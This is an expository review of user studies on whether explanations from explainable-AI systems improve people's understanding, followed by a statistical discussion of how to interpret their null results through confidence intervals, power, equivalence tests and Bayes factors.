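Explanations raised test scores in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. The table below compares the main experiments. "Higher" means significantly higher than in the group without an explanation, except in the last four rows, where every group saw some explanation. A dash means there is no comparison to report.

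| Study | What was explained | Forms compared | People | Objective understanding | Self-reported understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | University admissions | List of attributes; cases or charts, static or interactive | 199 | Higher with three of four interfaces | Higher with interactive interfaces |
| Wang and Yin | Reoffending; forest cover | None; four kinds of explanation | 782; 561 | Higher with some kinds, mostly for reoffending | Higher with some kinds |
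| Waterschoot and colleagues | Restaurant for a group | None; text; text with chart | 271 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Hein and colleagues | Weather and sleep apps | None; text; graphs | 293 | Higher with text | No significant difference |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Probability of a disease | Plain network; text; graphics; both | 124 | Higher with all three on most question types | – |
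| Wang, Boerman and colleagues | Film recommendations | None; text; text with illustrations | 277 | Higher with joint explanations | Higher with joint explanations |
| Wang | News recommendations | None; text | Dutch quota sample | Higher | Higher |
| Warren, Keane and Byrne | Alcohol limit for driving | None; cause; counterfactual | 127 | Higher with counterfactuals | – |
| Röber and colleagues | House prices | None; feature importance; counterfactual points or ranges | 236 | No significant difference | – |
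| Shymanski and colleagues | Age to claim a pension | None; empty text; useful text | 189 | Useful text beat empty text; unclear against none | No significant difference between the texts |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Model with unnamed inputs | Counterfactuals with or without sliders | 64 | No gain from sliders | Lower with sliders |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Loans | Counterfactual points or ranges | 252 | Higher with ranges | Higher with ranges |
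| Baer and colleagues | Classes of line graphs | Heatmaps of varying accuracy | 200 | Higher with accurate heatmaps | 59% felt they understood with perfect heatmaps, 37% with the worst |
| Truss and colleagues | Seven AI systems | Charts with or without generated text | 128 | – | Higher with text |

In seven of the first ten rows, at least one explanation clearly raised objective understanding. Many of the null results are single comparisons in experiments that also found a gain, so the record is better than the number of null results suggests. For instance, Hein and colleagues detected a benefit from text but not from graphs. The restaurant and house-price experiments were the only ones in which no explanation measurably raised objective understanding. However, this count slightly overstates how well explanations work, because testing four explanations gives researchers four chances to find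 a gain by luck.

### What reviews find

Rong and colleagues describe the effects of explanations on objective understanding as mixed. Their survey lists eleven papers that compared understanding with and without explanations. Four report improvements and three report none. In two of those three, scores fell with some explanations. The other four report improvements with only some methods or tasks. One of these, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested several methods, including LIME, which estimates how much each input counted towards a prediction. The study detected a benefit from LIME for tabular data but not for text.

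Self-reported understanding improved more often, in eight of eleven papers. These counts give small and large studies equal weight. They also overlap with the table above, because both include the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Wang and Yin.

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people making decisions with two possible answers. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but just 0.09 better than people who saw only the predictions (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a difference of 0.09, the average person with an explanation would outperform about 54 per cent of those who saw only the predictions. If explanations made no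 difference, that figure would be 50 per cent.

Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers hadn't said how they assigned people to groups. The gain from explanations was 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Removing just the four high-risk studies, out of 33, lowered the average to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with about half as many articles, also put the gain at 0.09, so the newer studies made the estimate more precise without changing it.

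Haag's meta-analysis covers decisions and excludes studies that asked people to predict the model's output. Someone can learn how a model works and still not know when to overrule it, so explanations that improve decisions only slightly could improve understanding more.

A similar average for objective understanding would be hard to calculate because researchers measure it in so many ways. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers and found that researchers had measured 30 qualities, often under overlapping names. Only 19 of the papers shared an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire, with another paper in the sample. Text raised scores by 24 percentage points in the app experiment, and the text group led by six points in the restaurant study. But people had to recognise a description in one test and work out a choice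 in the other, so the difference is weak evidence about which text was better.

### Text, graphics and preferences

In the table, text has a more consistent record than graphics. Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, compared more forms of explanation than any experiment above. They asked 375 people to rate the credibility of online statements from 1 to 100. Five groups had help from an AI, which gave its assessment and supporting evidence in different forms. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

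| Form | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Text with charts | 49.6% |
| Speech with charts | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

The control group didn't get the AI's assessment, so the experiment can't show what an explanation adds to that assessment. It also didn't test understanding. The AI was always right, so people could do well by copying it. Accuracy rose from 35.5 per cent on the first statement to 63.2 per cent on the fourth, which suggests that many people learned to copy it.

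People did better when charts came with text or speech than with charts alone, but adding charts to text or speech made no significant difference. This may be partly because the text and speech began with a plain verdict, such as "somewhat credible", while the charts showed only the percentages behind it.

*Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (2016) reports the same pattern in a weather game. Players won more money with text and graphics than with graphics alone (p = 0.03), but not significantly more than with text alone. In the Bayesian network experiment, too, the clearest advantage of the combination was over graphics alone. The evidence that adding text to graphics helps is therefore fairly good, and much stronger than the evidence for adding graphics to text. The advantage of text may disappear when a graphic prints exactly the same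 figures, as the number lines in the loan experiment did.

People's preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves their understanding. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested an app that recommends exercises and advice to people with chronic pain. One explanation was a text on why a recommendation might help, and the other was a graphic showing which of the user's answers had led to it. Each of the 262 participants used the app first with one of these explanations and then with both.

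About 84 per cent of participants who started with the graphic preferred the combination of graphic and text, as did 74 per cent of those who started with the text. But when participants rated each version separately, the combination was significantly better only on usefulness. Ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction did not differ significantly. People may like having both without feeling that the system is any clearer. Everyone saw the combination last, which may also have influenced their choice. The researchers did not test participants' understanding.

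### The illusion of explanatory depth

Ratings can also mislead because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, a tendency the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people lowered their ratings of their own knowledge of a device or natural phenomenon after trying to explain how it works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using an explained AI. Their participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. One group of 107 people took part online and another of 40 took part in video calls with a moderator. They rated their understanding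 from 1 to 7 at several points:

| When participants gave the rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants felt they understood more after seeing explanations, and neither writing nor taking the test changed that much. Only after seeing their results did they rate their understanding lower, and it fell below their ratings from before any explanation. The lower ratings were justified, because participants had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

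Chromik and colleagues suggest that shaded tables might encourage the illusion because people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. The shading showed what each fact contributed to one borrower's result, but not how the facts affected each other. The researchers also suggest that people have no clear idea of what a complete understanding would look like, so they don't notice what is missing.

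The illusion can explain why ratings sometimes rise when scores don't, as when users of the simulated diabetes app felt better informed but predicted its advice no more accurately. It may also help explain null results for self-reported understanding. If people in a control group already think they understand, as in the app experiment, an explanation can't raise other participants' ratings much above theirs.

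The illusion doesn't explain the admissions experiment, where white-box charts raised people's scores but not their self-ratings, unless the charts themselves weakened it. To test for the illusion, researchers could have people with and without explanations predict a few cases, show them their results, and then ask them to rate their own understanding. If the explanations had raised only confidence, the gap in ratings between the two groups should close.

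### Learning the rule without an explanation

Researchers have proposed several causes for the null results on objective understanding, and more than one may apply to the same experiment. Two fit the results in the table best, though neither fits all of them: the control group could learn the system's behaviour without explanations, or the explanations didn't contain the information needed for the test.

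An explanation can add little if people can work out the system from what they already see. Everyone in the restaurant study saw all the ratings and 24 of the software's choices, and everyone in the house-price experiment saw dozens of the AI's predictions. By contrast, text explanations helped users of the weather and sleep apps, who otherwise saw only a result. The alien game supports this idea most directly because the researchers varied how hard the system was to work out. Players who saw counterfactuals identified the important plants significantly better than the control group, but only in the harder version.

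But the control group in the restaurant study got nearly half of the counterfactual questions wrong, so it had room to improve, and explanations still didn't help with those questions. Many explanations also failed on forest cover, where few people could have relied on common sense. In the drink-driving experiment, counterfactuals produced a small gain even though the control group had seen the app's answers for 40 people.

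Researchers could test this by repeating the restaurant study with different numbers of training cases, from none to thirty. If people learn the rule from examples, the explanations should help most when there are no training cases and less as the number grows. Hiding the ratings from half of each group would also show whether the visible data matter.

### Stopping at good enough

Waterschoot and colleagues suspect that their participants stopped thinking about the software once they understood it well enough for their purposes. Psychologists and economists call this satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one, as a diner does by ordering the most popular dish without reading the whole menu. According to the theory of bounded rationality, people satisfice because they have limited time, information and mental capacity.

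Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether explanations encourage people to settle for a good-enough understanding of a model. They gave 119 people with experience of machine learning some census data and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted errors in the data; for example, they changed the ages of some high earners to 38. The control group had to find or write the code for any explanation they wanted, while other groups got ready-made charts or interactive tools.

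People with ready-made charts spent a fifth as much time as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. The interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to make people think harder, did not improve accuracy either. In an exploratory analysis, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism.

This is good evidence that a ready-made explanation can replace thinking that would have taught people more. If something similar happened in the restaurant study, the text might have told people the rule but also led them to look less carefully at the ratings, so their scores stayed about the same. However, the control group in the census experiment could produce its own explanations, so the experiment did not test explanations against having none. The participants were also professionals, who may have their own reasons for stopping early. In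 *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove novices' use of such tools, while efficiency and caution drove experts' use.

The restaurant participants took longer than the researchers had expected, which doesn't suggest that they were rushing. Paying for correct answers should also make people less willing to settle for a good-enough answer, and explanations did help in the admissions and Bayesian network experiments, which paid for correct answers. But in the house-price experiment, more accurate participants had a better chance of winning a gift card, and explanations made no measurable difference to participants' predictions of the AI's prices. A direct test would offer a random half of each group a bonus for correct answers. If people satisfice, explanations should help more when there is a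 bonus.

### Explanations that people don't read

A simpler possibility is that people skip the explanation. Half the participants in the experiment with generated text spent less than 15 seconds on a page of about 200 words. In the film experiment, people who looked at an explanation longer understood the recommender better. Speech is harder to skim than text, which might be why it scored highest in the credibility experiment, although the researchers didn't report a significant difference between speech and text.

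Skipping the explanation is a less convincing reason for the null result in the restaurant study, where the explanation was one sentence that appeared in six training cases. Users of the weather and sleep apps must have read their two-sentence explanations, or their scores wouldn't have gone up.

More time with an explanation may not help much either. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, people with a moderator spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes online. They answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 2.66 online, so even the people who spent longer were far from understanding the model. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two settings, and the online participants had more formal education, so the extra time may have helped more than the small difference in scores suggests.

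Researchers can tell whether people didn't read an explanation or didn't understand it by asking them to repeat it before the test. Those who can't repeat it probably didn't read it or have forgotten it. If those who can repeat it do no better than the control group, the explanation failed to help them for some other reason.

### Pictures that add mental work

Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on learning, is based on the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A chart next to a sentence gives them more to look at, and they also have to work out how the two relate. The restaurant results are consistent with this, since people who saw the sentence alone scored about five points higher than those who also saw the chart. In the film experiment, illustrations weakened the benefits of joint explanations.

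According to Robbemond and colleagues, the theory predicts that using more than one form can extend what people can hold in mind, and that pictures should work better with speech than with text. Their results lean that way, at 55.3 per cent for speech with charts and 49.6 per cent for text with charts. But people who only listened did just as well as those who also saw charts, so the charts had no visible benefit.

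Other results count against overload as a general cause. The combination of text and graphics did best in the Bayesian network experiment, where the task was much more demanding than choosing a restaurant. In the pain app, some people found the combination overwhelming at first glance, but according to Szymanski and colleagues, most objections came from people who didn't need the extra information. The five-point gap in the restaurant study could easily be due to chance, and overload from pictures can't explain why text alone made no significant difference in that study.

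Researchers could measure how much mental effort a chart takes by giving participants a second task, such as memorising a string of digits before reading an explanation and recalling the digits afterwards. If charts use up mental capacity, this task should lower test scores more for people who see a sentence and a chart than for people who see only the sentence.

### Tests that ask for something else

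Explanations helped most with questions that people could answer directly from them. In the Bayesian network experiment, they helped a great deal with such questions but made no detectable difference when people had to reason further. Similarly, ranges helped people answer the loan questions, when the ranges were on the screen, but did not measurably help them predict the AI's price for a new house.

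Haag discusses cognitive fit theory, which would predict this. According to the theory, people do better when information comes in a form that suits the task, because they don't have to convert it first. In the meta-analysis, the type of explanation alone made no significant difference to decisions, as one would expect if the best type depends on the task. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Arora and colleagues in which the results did depend on the task. People became better at changing an input to a simple model so that its output changed. They did not become significantly better at predicting a model's output, so the researchers would have reported a null result if they had tested only prediction.

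The restaurant study is the main difficulty for this account. Two of its three sentences stated the whole rule that people had to apply in the test, but there was still no significant gain. It is therefore hard to argue that people lacked the information they needed, at least for the simulation and error-detection questions. But the counterfactual questions also required a series of calculations that no sentence demonstrated.

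One experiment could test both points by giving some participants the rule and others the rule with a worked counterfactual example, then asking everyone all three types of question. If fit is what matters, the example should help mainly with counterfactual questions.

### Tests that are too short or too easy

The restaurant test had only two questions of each type. Each error-detection question had two possible answers, so a quarter of the people who knew nothing would have got both right by guessing. Lucky guesses add variation unrelated to the explanations, which makes a real difference harder to detect, particularly when the groups are small.

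Suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in scores on a six-question test, and an explanation raises real understanding by 0.4 standard deviations. Test scores would then rise by only about 0.28 standard deviations. With 24 questions of the same kind, luck would account for a fifth of the variation and the rise would be about 0.36. Easy questions also reduce the measured effect, because people who would have got them right without the explanation can't improve on them.

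But the length of a test doesn't always determine whether it detects an effect. Hein and colleagues detected the benefit of text with one question per app, while Röber and colleagues had people predict the AI's price for 20 houses and detected no effect. And the counterfactual questions in the restaurant study were certainly not too easy.

This cause is the easiest to check. Researchers could rerun the restaurant study with the same explanations and 24 questions of varied difficulty, then compare the groups on the full test and on random sets of six questions. If the original test was too short, the groups should differ clearly on the full test but on only some of the sets of six.

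## What a non-significant result can and cannot show

Most of the causes proposed for the restaurant result apply only if the explanations made little or no difference, which the study doesn't establish. Because Waterschoot and colleagues found no significant difference from the control group, they write that more detail "did not have an impact on user understanding" and advise designers to look for ways other than explanations to improve it. But a study can also produce a null result when explanations do help, if it is too small to detect the benefit.

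Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect is a mistake that researchers have long known about and still make. Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers against it in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Aczel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, examined 137 non-significant findings reported in the abstracts of three psychology journals. In 72 per cent of cases, the researchers who reported the finding had wrongly concluded that there was no effect.

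### The restaurant result as a range

A confidence interval shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data. The restaurant article doesn't give one for the gap between the groups, but its published figures are enough for a rough calculation:

1. Averaging the three types of question gives 69 per cent correct without an explanation, 75 per cent with text and 70 per cent with text and a chart. The gain from text is about 6 points (6.3 before rounding).
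2. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, and the two groups had 90 and 91 people. The standard error of the gap is therefore 25 × √(1/90 + 1/91), or about 3.7 points.
3. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, from roughly −1 to 14 points.

If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes gains of more than ten points, which most designers would welcome from a single sentence. For text with a chart, the gain is about 1 point, with an interval from −6 to 9.

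The result for self-reported understanding is similarly imprecise. Ratings had a standard deviation of 1.36 on the seven-point scale, so the interval for the difference between two groups extends about 0.4 points either way.

### What the study was large enough to detect

Waterschoot and colleagues did plan their sample size, around an effect size of 0.25. This effect size, called f, measures how widely the group averages spread. If three groups averaged 65, 72.5 and 80 per cent on this test, f would be almost exactly 0.25, so the researchers planned to detect a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst groups, more than twice the gap they observed.

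Their minimum of 257 people applies to the interaction between explanations and merging rules, which is harder to detect than the effect of explanations alone. For explanations alone, the study had more than 90 per cent power to detect a 15-point spread, by a rough calculation. So the null result is good evidence against an effect that large, but not against a smaller one.

It's easy to confuse f with the standardised difference between two groups, which is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation. A standardised difference of 0.25 would be only about 6 points on this test. To detect a standardised difference d with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each group, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. For a difference of 0.25, that is about 250 people per group.

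| True gain on the restaurant test | Standardised difference | Chance of a significant result with 90 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.2 | 27% | 390 |
| 6.25 points | 0.25 | 39% | 250 |
| 10 points | 0.4 | 76% | 100 |
| 15 points | 0.6 | 98% | 45 |

If every explanation raised scores by 6 points and every study had 90 people per group, about four in ten studies would show a significant gain and the rest a null result. Chance could therefore explain some of the disagreement between experiments, but the largest gains, such as those in the Bayesian network experiment, are too big to explain this way.

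Researchers still use an f of 0.25, the conventional "medium" effect, as a default. Xuan and colleagues assumed it when they planned their 2026 test of the Explanation Navigator, which gave them about 53 people per condition. The convention isn't based on how much a gain would matter to users.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) analysed 220 user studies and found that most gave no rationale for their sample size. In healthcare, the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) averaged 34.5 users, and 21 of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. A study that splits 16 people into two groups has 80 per cent power only for a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. On the restaurant test that would be 37 points, which is more than the 31 points the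 control group needed to reach a perfect score.

### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, which is why an equivalence test needs a margin. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data contradict that. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend a version called two one-sided tests. With a margin of ten points, it works like this for the text group:

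1. Assume that text lowers scores by ten points or more. The observed gain of 6.3 points is more than four standard errors away from a ten-point loss, so the data clearly contradict this assumption (p < 0.001).
2. Assume that text raises scores by ten points or more. The observed gain is only one standard error below ten points, so the data don't contradict this assumption (p = 0.16).
3. Take the larger of the two p-values. Equivalence requires both tests to be significant, so the result is not equivalence.

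A 90 per cent confidence interval also does not show equivalence, because it runs from just above zero to about 12.5 points and would have to lie entirely between −10 and 10.

Text alone is therefore neither significantly different from no explanation nor equivalent to it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls such a result undetermined. Text with a chart passes the equivalence test at this margin (p = 0.01), so there is fairly good evidence that it changed scores by less than ten points.

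A difference can also be both significant and equivalent if a large study detects an effect too small to matter. Haag estimates that adding explanations to an AI's predictions in decision tasks gives a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations over the predictions alone, which would be an example for anyone who sets the equivalence margin at 0.2.

Lakens gives an example of a null result that did support equivalence. An earlier study had reported that people who saw organic food made much harsher moral judgements than a control group. In a replication with 184 people, the average judgement on a seven-point scale was 5.22 for those who saw organic food and 5.25 for the control group. The test ruled out differences larger than 0.384 points (p = 0.004).

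### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. These p-values are calculated from the same restaurant figures, and values below 0.05 indicate equivalence:

| Margin | Text against no explanation | Text with chart against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10 points | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 15 points | 0.01 | < 0.001 |

Anyone who wanted to declare the text useless could choose a margin of 15 points, so researchers should fix the margin before they see the data. That is impossible here because the study is finished. For such cases, *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel et al., 2023) recommends showing how the result changes with the margin.

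Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, how small a result could be and still change what practitioners do. Adding a sentence to a restaurant app costs almost nothing, so a designer might do it for a gain of five percentage points, or three extra correct answers for every ten people who take the six-question test. An expensive interactive display might need to produce a larger gain. A small gain could also be worth having when the stakes are high, for example if it helps some rejected loan applicants notice a mistake.

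Researchers can also base the margin on what people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes research on back pain in which patients began to say they felt "slightly better" when their pain had fallen by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. In studies of explanations, researchers could measure how much higher people have to score on a test before they also get better at spotting and disputing wrong decisions.

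When no such information exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have enough people to detect reliably. With 90 people per group, that is about 10.5 points on the restaurant test. This margin is practical, but it reflects the researchers' budget more than users' needs. By Lakens's figures, a stricter margin of 0.2 standard deviations, or five points, requires 429 people per group for 80 per cent power, even if the true difference is zero.

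A finding of equivalence also applies only to the explanation and test the researchers used, so it wouldn't rule out a benefit from a more clearly worded explanation.

### Weighing two hypotheses with a Bayes factor

The restaurant figures are also enough to calculate a Bayes factor. Pawel and colleagues give a formula that needs only the observed difference, its standard error and a statement of which effects are plausible. For the text group, the calculation goes as follows:

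1. The first hypothesis is that text has no effect. The observed gain should then be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points due to chance.
2. The second hypothesis is that text has some effect. Suppose plausible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Adding chance variation gives √(10² + 3.7²), so the observed gain should have a standard deviation of about 10.7 points.
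3. At the observed gain of 6.3 points, the first bell curve has a height of 0.025 and the second a height of 0.031. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of 0.8.

The data are therefore about equally likely under both hypotheses. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that text has no effect should now put that chance at 44 per cent. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for no effect and one above 10 is strong evidence. The loan experiment's comparison of tables, sentences and number lines gave a factor of 22, which is strong evidence. For text with a chart in the restaurant study, the same calculation gives 2.7, which is just short of substantial.

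The result depends on which effects are considered plausible, much as an equivalence test depends on its margin. If the standard deviation of these effects is 5 points instead of 10, the factor for text falls to about 0.7, and if it is 20 points, the factor rises to 1.3, but none of these values is informative. Pawel and colleagues use a much wider default, equivalent to 50 points on this test. It would give a factor of 3.2, which seems to favour no effect, but under that default a 50-point gain would be unremarkable, and the control group had only 31 points left to gain. The restaurant researchers had predicted an improvement, so one could also exclude harmful effects from the plausible ones. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the data would then be about 2.4 times as likely if text helps as if it does nothing.

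Repeating a small study and getting another null result doesn't show that there is no effect either. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 null results from a project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project had counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. Even with a generous margin, both experiments showed equivalence in only 4 of the 15 cases, and both had a Bayes factor above 3 in only one. Combining the data from two restaurant studies would be more useful than counting two null results, because it would narrow the interval.

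### When text is significant and graphs are not

In the weather and sleep app experiment, text significantly raised objective understanding compared with no explanation, while graphs did not. These two results don't show that text works better than graphs.

Suppose a repeat of the restaurant study found gains of 8 points from text and 5 points from a chart. With 90 people per group, the gain from text would be significant (p = 0.03) and the gain from the chart would not (p = 0.18). But the two gains would differ by only 3 points, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.42).

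Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, shows that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 can easily come from two runs of the same experiment. The two estimates would differ by 1.5 times the standard error of either one, but by only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference, which is larger because both estimates vary by chance.

Hein and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing text and graphs directly. The interval for text's lead ran from 3 to 23 percentage points, which justifies their conclusion that text improved understanding more than these graphs did. For self-reported understanding, neither text nor graphs differed significantly from the control group, but text scored significantly higher than graphs. Anyone who looked only at the two null results could wrongly conclude that the formats were equally good.

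### Many comparisons

The restaurant study's table of scores allows nine comparisons. If explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered all the questions, so the actual chance is different but still well above 5 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which would lower it here to about 0.006. The text group's nine-point lead in error detection has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would not be significant after the correction.

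Corrections for multiple tests make real effects harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.05, a study needs about 300 people per group instead of 250 to have the same chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.25. A null result is therefore weaker evidence of no effect after a strict correction than without one. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming one or two main outcomes in advance and treating results on the rest as ideas to test in later experiments.

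### Results that nobody publishes

Null results may also be more common than the published record suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* describes an experiment in which clinical psychologists rated abstracts with non-significant results as less likely to be submitted, read or cited.

*Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) discusses priming, the idea that a subtle cue can change how people behave afterwards. About 76 per cent of the priming studies in one analysis reported significant results, although their estimated average power was 12 per cent. If researchers had published every result and had not searched their data for significant ones, only about 12 per cent should have been significant. These figures don't show that research on explanations is equally affected, but Haag's finding that studies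 with a higher risk of bias report larger gains is a reason for caution.

Selective publication also exaggerates the size of effects. With 90 people per group, a gain on the restaurant test must be at least 7.3 points to be significant. If the true gain were 5 points and only significant results were published, every published gain would be too large, and the average would be about 9.6 points.

Preregistration leaves a public record that helps others look for missing studies. But it doesn't make a study larger, and researchers can still leave a preregistered study unpublished. Registered Reports deal with non-publication because, before researchers collect any data, the journal agrees to publish the study. A Registered Report on restaurant explanations could set a five-point margin in advance and recruit about 430 people per group, and the journal would publish the result whether or not the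 text helped.
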